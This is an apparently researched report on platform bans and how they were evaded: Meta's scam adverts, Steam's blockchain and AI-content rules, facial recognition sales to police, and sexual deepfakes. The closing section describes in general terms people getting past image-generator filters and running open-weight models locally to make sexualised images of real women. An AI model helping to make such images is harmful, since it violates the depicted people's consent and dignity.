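Leathern, who had left Facebook in 2020, told Reuters that the share of abusive adverts among those Meta sold in China was "not defensible". He had overseen Facebook's identity checks on political advertisers, which began in 2018, and had expected the company to extend them. Such checks address the weakness of the licence rule because they stop a banned swindler from simply returning under a new name. Google announced in 2020 that it would check all advertisers, and by 2025 it had covered more than 90% of them. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded,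 without giving reasons, that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Meta estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue in lost business, and decided to do it only where the law required it.

Taiwan required platforms to verify advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam advert from an unverified one. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. The Taiwanese government reported a 96% drop in investment scam adverts, but it had also begun scanning Meta's adverts with its own software. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29%. Meta then showed the blocked adverts more often to people in other countries.

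People in the United States reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, up from $0.26 billion in 2020, according to official figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). These figures cover every kind of scam, including those that didn't begin with an advert.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which sets out large platforms' duties to their users. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts, some with AI-made images of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment, and suggests that Meta verify its advertisers. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*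 (2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. On 2024 revenue that would be nearly $10 billion, more than the roughly $7 billion a year that Meta was earning from the adverts it considered most clearly fraudulent.

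## Steam's bans on blockchain games and on AI-generated content

Valve inspects what it sells more closely than Facebook or Google inspected cryptocurrency adverts, and it enforced both bans through the same review. The ban on blockchain games has held, but Valve replaced its ban on AI-generated content with a disclosure rule. By November 2026, more than half of the new games on Steam declared AI content.

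The bans mattered because most PC games reach customers through Steam. Valve does not publish Steam's market share, but a common estimate is about three-quarters of PC game sales, a figure the studio Wolfire Games used in an antitrust lawsuit against Valve. A studio that Valve turns away can still sell its game elsewhere, but it loses the store where most of its customers shop.

### The rule against tokens

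In a blockchain game, players own some of their weapons, characters or currency as tokens, which they can sell for cryptocurrency outside the game without the studio's help.

Valve added its rule against blockchain games to its instructions without announcing it, and studios learned of it before the public did. On 30 September 2021 the maker of Light Nite, a shooter that paid winners tiny amounts of bitcoin, said that Valve had removed the game. On 14 October SpacePirate, the developer of Age of Rust, announced that Valve was removing all blockchain games. According to GeekWire, Age of Rust contained a hidden item worth 20 bitcoin, then about $1.22 million, to whoever found it. Enforcement was patchy at first. Days after SpacePirate's announcement, Steam still offered Mir4, a Korean online game with around 47,000 players, who could turn a mined resource into a cryptocurrency.

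SpacePirate also gave the only explanation at the time. In a message quoted by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the developer wrote that, in Valve's view, Steam does not allow "items that can have real-world value".

Taken literally, that reason makes little sense. Steam runs its own market for game items, and in 2020 a collector paid $100,000 for a decorative item in Valve's shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. However, sellers on Steam's market receive credit they can spend only on Steam, and Valve takes a fee on each sale. The owner of a token can sell it anywhere for money, and Valve would earn nothing from the sale.

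PC Gamer's *Steam bans all games with NFTs or cryptocurrency* (2021) suggested that the rule stemmed from legal trouble Valve had in 2016 because gambling websites had used Counter-Strike items as betting chips. Gabe Newell, Valve's co-founder, gave interviewers another reason in February 2022, saying that Valve did not want to deal with many people in the field and that about half of the bitcoin payments Steam had once accepted were fraudulent.

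### Epic's open door

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a rival store, was little more enthusiastic about NFTs than Newell. In September 2021 he called the field "an intractable mix of scams", with some interesting technology in it, and said that Epic would not touch it. After news of Valve's ban, he said that the Epic Games Store would welcome blockchain games if they obeyed the law, disclosed their terms and carried an age rating. Epic still would not use the technology in its own games.

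Later that month the campaign group Fight for the Future, the trade association Blockchain Game Alliance and more than two dozen game companies published an open letter asking Valve to drop the ban, but Valve kept it. Epic's store offered its first game with NFTs, Blankos Block Party, in September 2022 and later added dozens more.

Studios that also wanted Steam's customers could use the gap in the rule's wording by keeping the tokens out of the Steam version. Off the Grid, a shooter whose players can trade items as tokens, launched on Epic's store in 2024 and on Steam in 2025, with token trading on marketplaces outside Steam. This workaround still gives Valve roughly what the rule requires.

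The rule was still on Valve's list of forbidden content in March 2026. Valve changed its release rules that November to clear a backlog of approvals, according to *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* (Dent, 2026).

### What became of token games

Valve gave up little by keeping the ban, because most players lost interest in these games. The biggest was Axie Infinity, in which players bred and battled NFT creatures. About 2.7 million people played it each day at its peak in November 2021, and some players in the Philippines treated it as a job. The token players earned fell from more than 30 US cents in mid-2021 to less than one cent at times in 2022, and most of the players left. In March 2022, thieves stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from the network the game ran on.

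The French publisher Ubisoft had its own store, so it did not need Valve's permission to offer NFTs. It began giving them out in one of its shooters in December 2021 and stopped four months later.

NFTs in general did no better. In September 2023 the website dappGambl found that 69,795 of 73,257 NFT collections, about 95%, had a market value of zero. Most of the collections examined had nothing to do with games, so the figure is only a rough guide to demand for blockchain games.

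Valve's ban probably did little to cause the collapse. PC Gamer observed in 2021 that games with NFTs were more often found on phones or their own websites than on Steam, and Axie reached its peak without Steam. The ban may have kept a few better studios from trying, but Epic's store was open to them and no hit on the scale of Axie appeared there.

### The refusal of AI content

In mid-2023 a developer's complaint, which TechPowerUp described, revealed that Valve was refusing AI-generated content under an unpublished policy. Valve took over a week to reject the game, although it had approved the developer's earlier games within a day or two. By the developer's account, the first version contained a few obviously AI-made pictures. The developer then edited them by hand until they no longer looked AI-made, and Valve rejected the game again.

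Companies train image generators on huge numbers of existing images, often without the artists' permission. Valve required developers to show that they had rights to those images. Few could, because the companies behind the popular tools had not obtained the rights themselves. This copyright requirement therefore worked as a ban on the technology, even though Valve said it did not want to discourage the use of AI.

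On 10 January 2024 Valve shifted its review of AI use from the training material to the finished game. Under Valve's current instructions, reviewers judge AI output as they judge all other content, and developers promise not to infringe copyright instead of giving the proof that Valve used to demand. Kerr (2024) reported in *Valve welcomes AI games onto Steam* that Valve expected to release "the vast majority of games" that use AI.

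The law had not become clearer in those months, since no American court had yet decided whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. Valve had instead moved more of the risk onto developers. It apologised for taking so long, and Sports Illustrated (2024) quotes its promise to keep learning from "the legal progress around AI". Valve justified the change by its goal of "shipping as many games as possible" (TechRadar, *Valve softens its stance on AI-generated content*, 2024), but it has not applied that goal to blockchain games.

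The new rules separate content that developers make with AI before release, such as a painted background, from content that AI generates while someone is playing, such as a character's replies. Reviewers cannot check the second kind before release, a difficulty Apple also had with Flash Player. Valve therefore asks developers what safeguards will stop the AI from producing anything illegal during play. It still refuses sexual content generated this way, citing "legal and customer risks".

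### What the disclosure figures measure

Outsiders can count developers' declarations on Steam's store pages. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* sorted them by year of release in December 2026:

| Release year | Games with an AI disclosure | Share of games checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 1,892 | 11.2% |
| 2025 | 3,891 | 20.1% |
| 2026, so far | 12,611 | 41.0% |

GaugeDB leaves out adult-only games, whose store pages are visible only to people with a Steam account.

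Monthly counts show the same rise. CriticalPixel's figure of 49.9% for October 2026 came from a community analysis of 63,600 releases, which found that the share of games disclosing AI content was 1.7% in January 2024. The Chinese site 3DM's *2026年10月Steam新作AI内容比例升至49.9%* (2026) adds that the share was 26.4% in October 2025, but cautions that the analysis came without a full account of its method. Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) reports that 2,790 of the games released in November 2026, or 53%, disclosed AI content.

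Tom's Hardware's *1 in 5 Steam games released in 2025 use generative AI* reported that 7,818 titles disclosed using generative AI, up from about 1,000 a year earlier. That total covers Steam's whole catalogue, but it is easy to mistake for 2025's releases alone because the headline put it beside the share for that year's new games. Totally Human Media, the firm that did the research, found that these titles made up 7% of the roughly 114,126 games on Steam on 13 July 2025, against 1.1% in April 2024, according to WN Hub's *A study reveals that 7% of the entire game catalog on Steam*. GaugeDB counted about half as many among all of 2025's releases.

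GaugeDB counts about 6,250 games released up to the end of 2025 that disclose AI use, fewer than Totally Human Media had already found by July. The missing adult-only games may explain the gap if their makers use AI unusually often.

About a fifth of the demos in the June 2026 Steam Next Fest, Valve's recurring festival of free demos, disclosed AI use, according to *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* (Washenko, 2026). Another count gives a similar share, with nearly 1,700 of about 8,600 demos. But *Valve cancels February's Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days* (Popa, 2026) reported that October's event had 7,240 demos, 65% more than June's, which puts June's total near 4,400. A fifth of that would be about 880 demos. The share looks sound, but the two totals can't both describe the June event unless they count different things.

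In January 2026 Valve also rewrote its AI disclosure form to ask about content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", PC Gamer reported. The new wording, quoted by GosuGamers, includes artwork, sound, story and translation, and the question also covers the store page. A developer who only used AI to help write code would no longer need to declare it.

Narrowing the question probably had little effect on the totals. We Love It's *AI Disclosures* found that 65.6% of released games with a disclosure had used AI for two-dimensional images and only 13.9% for code. The share of new games with a disclosure has still nearly doubled in the year since October 2025.

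A disclosure doesn't show how much of a game AI made, since a game with one generated texture counts the same as one built mostly from generated material. It also relies on the developer's honesty. The figures are a poor guide to how much AI content Steam sells, but they clearly show that Valve now accepts a great deal of what it refused in 2023.

### Too many games to review

Steam released 2,887 games in September 2026. In November it released 5,253, more than in all of 2016. By 30 November reviews had slowed so much that Valve cancelled the Next Fest planned for February 2027, Popa reported. The announcement did not mention AI, but a July 2026 study of more than 53,000 games attributed 60 to 90% of the growth in monthly releases to games using AI and found that almost none of them make money, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*.

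Valve declined a chance to bring back some kind of ban. At a meeting with developers in South Korea on 27 October, Tom Giardino of Valve's Steam business team said that the company didn't want to act as a gatekeeper over developers' tools (Output Lag, *Valve won't ban AI-made games*, 2026). Giardino recalled that three years earlier he had been persuading developers to join events with only 50 or 100 games (薯泥, *Valve承認Steam AI垃圾遊戲氾濫但解方還在想 暫不限制開發者上架*, 2026). Valve preferred to improve its recommendations so that players would see fewer poor games.

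Valve has since tried to save its reviewers' time with a rule that applies however a game was made. Developers must run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, because some had been sending in versions that nobody had played on Steam. Valve is also hiring more reviewers.

Small developers had a more serious complaint. PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem* reported that some were reluctant to show their work because others might quickly copy it. Extortionists had begun emailing developers about AI-made clones, and in one case they demanded $200 in Steam items. Those items evidently had real-world value to the extortionists, although Valve had reportedly removed blockchain games five years earlier because their items could have such value.

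### Why Valve kept one ban and dropped the other

Valve applied both bans through the same review process, so neither strict inspection nor Steam's size can explain why their outcomes differed.

Whether a ban holds probably depends most on how useful the technology is to ordinary developers. In the Game Developers Conference's survey published in January 2022, 70% of respondents said their studios had no interest in NFTs, so a ban on tokens took nothing from them. AI helps with tasks that nearly every small studio has. Besides game art, 28.9% of the games on We Love It's list that disclosed using AI used it for marketing images, 17.2% for music and 17.0% for translation. Only 2.2% generated content while the game ran, so most of these developers were making ordinary games more cheaply.

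One problem with this explanation is that Valve reversed its AI policy in January 2024, when only 1.7% of new games disclosed using AI, so there can't have been many developers pressing for the change. Valve seems to have acted on what it expected to happen. It wrote in its instructions that tools will change a lot over the years and that many developers are finding ethical ways to use AI.

Token markets are also easier to detect than AI content. A studio can't easily hide a token market from reviewers, because players have to find the market in order to use it. Hidden blockchain code is harder to spot, and in 2018 Steam sold a disguised cryptocurrency miner called Abstractism before anyone noticed. AI pictures can pass for human work after some retouching. GaugeDB's count includes 163 games from 2023 that now carry an AI disclosure, so some AI content may have passed review while Valve was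 refusing it, though developers can also add a disclosure after release. A lasting ban would have affected mainly careless or honest developers, but Valve has never given this as its reason for lifting the ban.

AI-generated content and blockchain games both carried legal risk. A developer's promise that a finished picture doesn't infringe copyright covers much of the risk from AI-generated art, and Valve can remove the game if a rights holder complains. The risk in token games comes from what players and outside buyers do with the tokens after release, including gambling and fraud, and a studio can't promise much about that. Epic accepted such games on conditions, so the risk did not force Valve to refuse them. Valve had less reason than Epic to take the risk because it already earned fees from a market in game items that tokens would compete with.

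Competition from rival stores does little to explain why Valve kept its blockchain ban but relaxed its AI ban. Epic admitted blockchain games, and in 2023 Sweeney said that the company did not ban games for using new technologies, including AI. Valve therefore faced the same competitor in both cases.

Falling demand helps explain why Valve's token ban lasted, though not why Valve imposed it, since October 2021 was close to the top of the market. After 2022 there was no popular token game that Steam's customers were missing, and the studios that had signed the open letter had little to bargain with. Demand for AI tools rose, and refusing games made with them, which was merely awkward in 2023, would have shut out about half of Steam's new games by late 2026. Valve's token rule has survived for five years, but a hit token game on Epic's store would have put much more pressure on it than anything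 so far.

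## The halt on selling facial recognition to police

Unlike Steam's customers, who hardly missed the token games, American police forces wanted facial recognition. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft refused to supply it, but most forces that used it were already buying from lesser-known companies. Amazon still refuses to supply police, yet their use of the technology has spread. The ban therefore counts as evaded, although no police force had to break a rule to get round it.

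### How a face search works

A face-matching service finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a list of numbers, called a template, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Unlocking a phone requires comparing the new template only with the owner's. A police search compares the template with every face in a database, often of arrest photos, and returns the faces whose similarity score passes a threshold. The customer can lower the threshold to miss fewer of the people the police are looking for, but the search then returns more innocent people.

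Amazon introduced Rekognition, its facial recognition service, in 2016 and began pitching it to police. Anyone could rent it, which made it easy to test. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) built a database of 25,000 arrest photos and searched it for every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33 and used Amazon's default settings. Rekognition matched 28 members to photos of other people.

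The ACLU had searched for 535 members, and Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* put the false match rate at just over 5%. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress, so about one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the others. Rekognition had made some 13 million comparisons, of which only about one in half a million was wrong. But a search of a large database makes so many comparisons that even a rare error will regularly show police an innocent person as a match.

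Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default similarity threshold of 80%, when police should use 95% or more. Amazon repeated the test at 99%, with a much larger database, and got no false matches. It also argued in a blog post, quoted in FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*, that false matches only show the need for a sensible threshold. This defense would be stronger if police followed Amazon's advice, but the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, its best-known police customer, said in early 2019 that it didn't set a threshold at all.

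### Buolamwini's audits

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a different function, in which software guesses whether a face is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. They then ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

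| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would not have known how badly the software did on darker-skinned women. Lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately. These were about as sharp as the European ones and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and made no errors on anyone else.

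In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. By then Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had released new versions and cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first study had not named, misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and 8.66% of faces overall. Amazon publicly attacked Buolamwini's methods.

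Amazon had a point when it said that guessing someone's sex is not the same as matching a face. Neither audit shows how often a police search returns the wrong person. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, reported on its tests of 189 face-matching algorithms. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate had little or no such gap. Pisani and O'Brien (2020) noted in *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year* that Amazon had not submitted its software.

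The NIST result matters for how long a ban can last, since a company that refuses to sell because the software makes mistakes will have less reason to refuse as the software improves. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken an objection to surveillance, and may strengthen it, because more accurate software is also better at following people.

### Four days in June 2020

George Floyd, a Black man, died on 25 May 2020 after a white police officer in Minneapolis knelt on his neck, and protests spread across the United States. Campaigners, investors and some Amazon employees had been asking the company for years to stop selling Rekognition to police.

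IBM acted first, writing to Congress on 8 June that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. The company cited concerns about mass surveillance and racial profiling.

Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The company gave Congress a year to write rules and exempted organisations that look for missing children and victims of human trafficking. It had cited the same uses in Rekognition's defence two years earlier, when BuzzFeed News asked about the ACLU's test.

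Microsoft was the last of the group to act, on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on it, grounded in human rights. He added that Microsoft wasn't selling any to them at the time.

IBM had given up a product, while Amazon and Microsoft kept theirs but refused to sell them to police. Microsoft's refusal depended on Congress, and Amazon's had an end date. An end date forces a company to decide again in public, and Amazon had to do so in May 2021, with no federal law in sight. It extended the pause indefinitely and declined to explain further, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

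### Who kept selling

Amazon gave up little police business by extending the halt. Pisani and O'Brien reported that Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, had searched public records and found only two American agencies using or testing Rekognition. The police in Orlando, Florida, had tried it and decided against it. The other, the Washington County sheriff's office, responded to Amazon's announcement by suspending facial recognition indefinitely. Garvie called the decision an important symbolic step by a company that was "not a major player".

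Her count may understate what Amazon gave up, because it describes the market in 2020. A service that any small police department could rent for a few dollars might have many more customers by now. Even so, Amazon has never had to choose between keeping the pause and avoiding a large loss of revenue, so the pause is weak evidence of what the company would do in that situation.

Many American agencies relied on NEC of Tokyo, Motorola Solutions of Chicago, or the European companies Idemia, Gemalto and Cognitec. None of these suppliers had joined the halt. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false match by software from DataWorks Plus, another supplier that did not join the halt. Detroit kept its system and tightened its oversight. Biometric Update's article on the extension reported that the city had spent an estimated $1.8 million on facial recognition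 since 2017 and used it in 117 investigations in 2020. The police chief blamed Williams's arrest on sloppy detective work, while Garvie said police too often treat the software as infallible.

Clearview AI has grown the most visibly. The New York company copies photographs from websites and social media and lets police search them. It had about three billion images in January 2020. In March 2023, its chief executive said it had 30 billion and had run nearly a million searches for American police. A 2022 settlement with the ACLU barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies but let it keep selling to police outside Illinois, which left law enforcement as its main market.

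None of this proves that police switched to these companies because of the halt. The only agency known to have been using Rekognition in earnest stopped running face searches altogether. The outside suppliers grew mostly by serving police who had never been Amazon's customers.

### What Amazon's pause covers

Amazon's announcement banned "police use" of its facial recognition without defining either word. Pisani and O'Brien asked at the time whether the ban covered federal agencies, and Amazon did not respond. The question came up again in January 2024, when journalists noticed an FBI project involving Rekognition, called Project Tyr, in the Justice Department's public list of its uses of AI.

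According to FedScoop, the project was in its "initiation" phase. The FBI wanted to adapt Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and video. That last category could easily include faces, but neither the department nor Amazon would say whether the FBI had access to face matching. The FBI had begun a trial of Rekognition in 2018, reportedly to search surveillance footage for faces, and the department did not explain what happened to that trial either.

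Amazon denied relaxing the pause, which it said applied to police departments that used face comparison "in connection with criminal investigations". Under that definition, an agency may still use Rekognition to recognise objects or look for missing people. The pause may also exclude immigration enforcement, which in the United States is largely a matter of civil law. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* explains that customers need separate permission to analyse faces, so the FBI could in principle use the rest of the service without it.

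Computer Weekly also checked archived copies of Amazon's terms of service. The limit to criminal investigations first appears in a copy from 26 June 2020, and a copy from two days earlier doesn't mention the pause. Amazon therefore added its narrow reading to the terms about two weeks after the announcement, which most people had understood more broadly, and did not invent it later to excuse the FBI. The terms also require law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition for criminal investigations to disclose their use of facial recognition, a condition that would make little sense if the pause barred all of them from using Rekognition.

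Caitlin Seeley George told FedScoop that a company can decide what its own promise means. She works for Fight for the Future, the campaign group that had asked Valve to readmit token games.

The same question arose in Britain, where Charles Forrest, a former account manager at Amazon's cloud business, alleged in a lawsuit that it had sold Rekognition to British police. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, documents from his case, which the outlet had not verified, describe searches across millions of police mugshots. Amazon denied breaking its pause, though it first stressed that the pause was voluntary and not a legal obligation. The Financial Times separately reported that British police had kept using Rekognition after June 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon firm*, which noted that Amazon had never publicly promised to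 close existing police accounts.

Forrest's case is unlikely to settle whether Amazon sold facial recognition to the police, because he sued over his dismissal and only has to show that Amazon treated him unlawfully. The Employment Appeal Tribunal gave a judgment in the case on 10 June 2025.

Amazon may not always know whether police are breaching the pause. In November 2026, its cloud business said it could not see customers' workloads, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The statement came after leaked documents indicated that the Israeli military, a customer the pause never covered, had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis with Rekognition. If Amazon cannot see police workloads either, it has to rely on its contracts and on outsiders who spot breaches.

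### What IBM and Microsoft did next

IBM's promise covered only "general-purpose" facial recognition. In August 2023 journalists reported that IBM had agreed to build a biometric matching platform for the British Home Office under a £54.7 million contract. The platform would match fingerprints first and faces later, for immigration officers and eventually police. IBM replied that it still did not sell general-purpose facial recognition, and that the platform could not process video, which mass surveillance would need. The contract fits IBM's wording, but few readers of the 2020 letter would have expected it.

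Microsoft extended its rule to its newer Azure OpenAI service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Some of those models can analyse photographs, and Microsoft bars American police from using the service for facial recognition. For police elsewhere, the 2024 terms banned only live recognition through mobile cameras, such as those officers wear on patrol. The rule could matter a good deal if general AI models become a cheap way to identify people, but police can get around it by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

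### Face scans for local police, and no federal law

By 2026 American police could get face matching from the federal government. In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. An officer scans the face of someone they have stopped, and the app compares it with more than 250 million government records, including visa files and photographs from airport checks. The app then displays either an instruction not to detain the person or a code for getting more information from ICE.

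NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reported that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of American citizens. About 1,300 police agencies take part in the programme for which ICE apparently designed the app. Some of them are probably using it already, since an internal document gives its launch date as September 2025. Garvie, by now at New York University, told NPR it was unclear whether officers needed any suspicion before scanning someone.

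The border agency had released a similar app for local police, according to 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants*. Federal immigration officers have their own app, Mobile Fortify, and the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems names NEC as the supplier. It is unclear whether the app for local police uses the same technology. Either way, a police department that gets face matching from the federal government does not need a contract with a facial recognition company. One company willing to supply the federal government can then serve more than a thousand departments, even if other companies refuse to sell to police.

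Congress has still not passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft asked for. In 2025 a group of senators called on ICE to stop using its mobile app, and NPR (2025) quoted one of them, Edward Markey, on the right to walk in public without surveillance. Markey was among the 28 members of Congress whom Rekognition had falsely matched in 2018. In September 2026 lawmakers revived a proposal that would require Congress to explicitly authorise federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Some states and cities have their own limits. In 2020 Daniel Castro, of an industry-backed think tank, warned that the lack of national rules would delay police use of the technology, but it spread without them.

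British police also use facial recognition without a dedicated law. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the London police's policy on live facial recognition, which checks passers-by against a list of wanted people. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, had been stopped after the system mistook him for his brother, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

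### Meta's return to face recognition

Meta's ban covered its own product, so it involved no police customers or outside suppliers. In November 2021 it shut down the Facebook feature that recognised people in photographs, and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion users. Over a third of Facebook's daily users had switched the feature on. Meta cited public concern and unclear rules, but it also had a strong financial reason. Earlier that year a judge had approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois, where companies need consent to collect face templates. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims.

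Those state laws made it expensive for Meta to collect face templates without consent. Illinois lets users sue for damages, while in Texas only the state can sue. But neither law banned the technology, and Meta shut down only one Facebook feature. In October 2024 it began testing face matching again, to catch scam adverts that used celebrities' faces.

Meta had also put unreleased code for a system called NameTag, which turned faces seen through its smart glasses into templates, into the app that runs the glasses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the code had been there since January 2026, while Meta was saying it had made no final decision about facial recognition. WIRED found the code in June on some 50 million phones. Meta removed it a day later and denied that the timing was related.

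A month later Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company was considering face identification for the glasses. He said that blind people most often asked to know who was in the room, and that people with brain injuries wanted help remembering whom they were talking to. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, quotes him as saying that these users want to recognise people they already know and aren't asking for a central database of faces. But the code Meta had removed also stored on the user's phone the faces of people it didn't recognise.

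## Bans on sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them

Police could keep buying facial recognition because several suppliers never joined the halt, but people who wanted sexual deepfakes had far fewer respectable suppliers. Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, mostly women, made without their consent. Reddit banned them in early 2018, and for years afterwards hardly any large company openly accepted them. They spread anyway, so the bans count as evaded. In late 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI began supplying them on a larger scale than any small website had.

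### Reddit's ban and the site that followed

In December 2017 Reddit users were making fake nude pictures of female celebrities with face-swapping software. Their forum had over 90,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it in February 2018 under public pressure (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). Reddit also rewrote its rules to forbid "involuntary pornography" across the site. Discord, Twitter and Pornhub announced bans around the same time.

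Within about a week, a new site called MrDeepFakes had opened, and many of the forum's members moved there. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public records in October and November 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. They counted about 43,000 videos depicting some 3,800 people, with 1.5 billion views in total. People could also commission videos on the site, and the researchers found 830 requests that offered payment. Only 58 posts gave a price, and the average was $87.50.

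MrDeepFakes claimed to ban deepfakes of anyone but celebrities, whom it defined by their number of followers on social media. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 of them, or 14%, fell far short of the threshold. They found no online presence for 29. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders with little or no following. Reddit's ban had moved the activity from a company that worried about its reputation to a site that barely enforced its own rules.

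Reddit's ban may still have delayed the growth of sexual deepfakes. Its forum had gathered 90,000 subscribers within months, while MrDeepFakes attracted little engagement in its first few years and grew quickly only from 2021, when interest in sexual deepfakes rose across the internet. Nobody knows how large the forum would have become without the ban.

### What the app stores let through

"Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Apple bars "overtly sexual or pornographic material" from its store. Google prohibits apps that claim to undress people, even if the developer presents them as a prank, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

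Two investigations less than three months apart reached opposite conclusions about these rules. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps in either store that were specifically aimed at making nude material, and concluded that the stores had apparently succeeded in banning them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, counted 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, 2026).

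The two counts are compatible if they measured different things. Offlimits looked for apps made to create sexual deepfakes, while the Tech Transparency Project counted apps that could create them, which may include general image and video apps. Reviewers can easily reject an app that advertises undressing, but to catch a face-swapping app whose developer never mentions nudity, they would have to try to misuse it.

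Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reported that the apps on the list had over 700 million downloads and had earned more than $117 million. Both figures include harmless uses of the apps, so they are a poor measure of the number of fake nudes. Greed is an unlikely explanation for lax enforcement. Apple and Google take up to 30% of such sales, according to Android Authority, so their combined share was about $35 million at most, which is trivial for either company.

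Many of the apps disappeared from the stores after the report. In April 2026, however, the Tech Transparency Project found that both companies were still approving some such apps and that their search and advertising systems sometimes promoted them (Campaign for Accountability, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, 2026). The stores had rated 31 of the apps as suitable for minors. In May, 55 American civil society groups wrote to state attorneys general asking them to sue the two companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter.

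### Models that anyone can download

The leading AI companies prohibit sexual images of real people. They can enforce this because their image generators run on the companies' own computers, where filters can block a request or a finished picture. The filters are imperfect, and Ding and colleagues cite reporting by WIRED that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

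An open-weight image model runs on the user's own machine, where the user can remove or ignore any filter. Users can also train a small add-on that teaches the model to draw one particular person, and share it online. The companies that host these files are therefore the last ones that can refuse to distribute them.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined two sites that host image models, Civitai and the larger, general-purpose Hugging Face, up to December 2024. On Civitai, the researchers found 34,439 models that uploaders had labelled "celebrity", which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. A few users had uploaded many of these models, including one who had uploaded 975. The researchers also labelled by hand 15,349 models from two popular model families across the two sites. Of those that depicted a real person, 96% depicted a woman.

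These totals cover models of identifiable people, whether or not anyone used them for sexual images. Uploaders tagged only 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". These tags surely understate the models' sexual use, since openly labelling a model as sexual risked its removal, but the researchers could not see what people made with the models at home.

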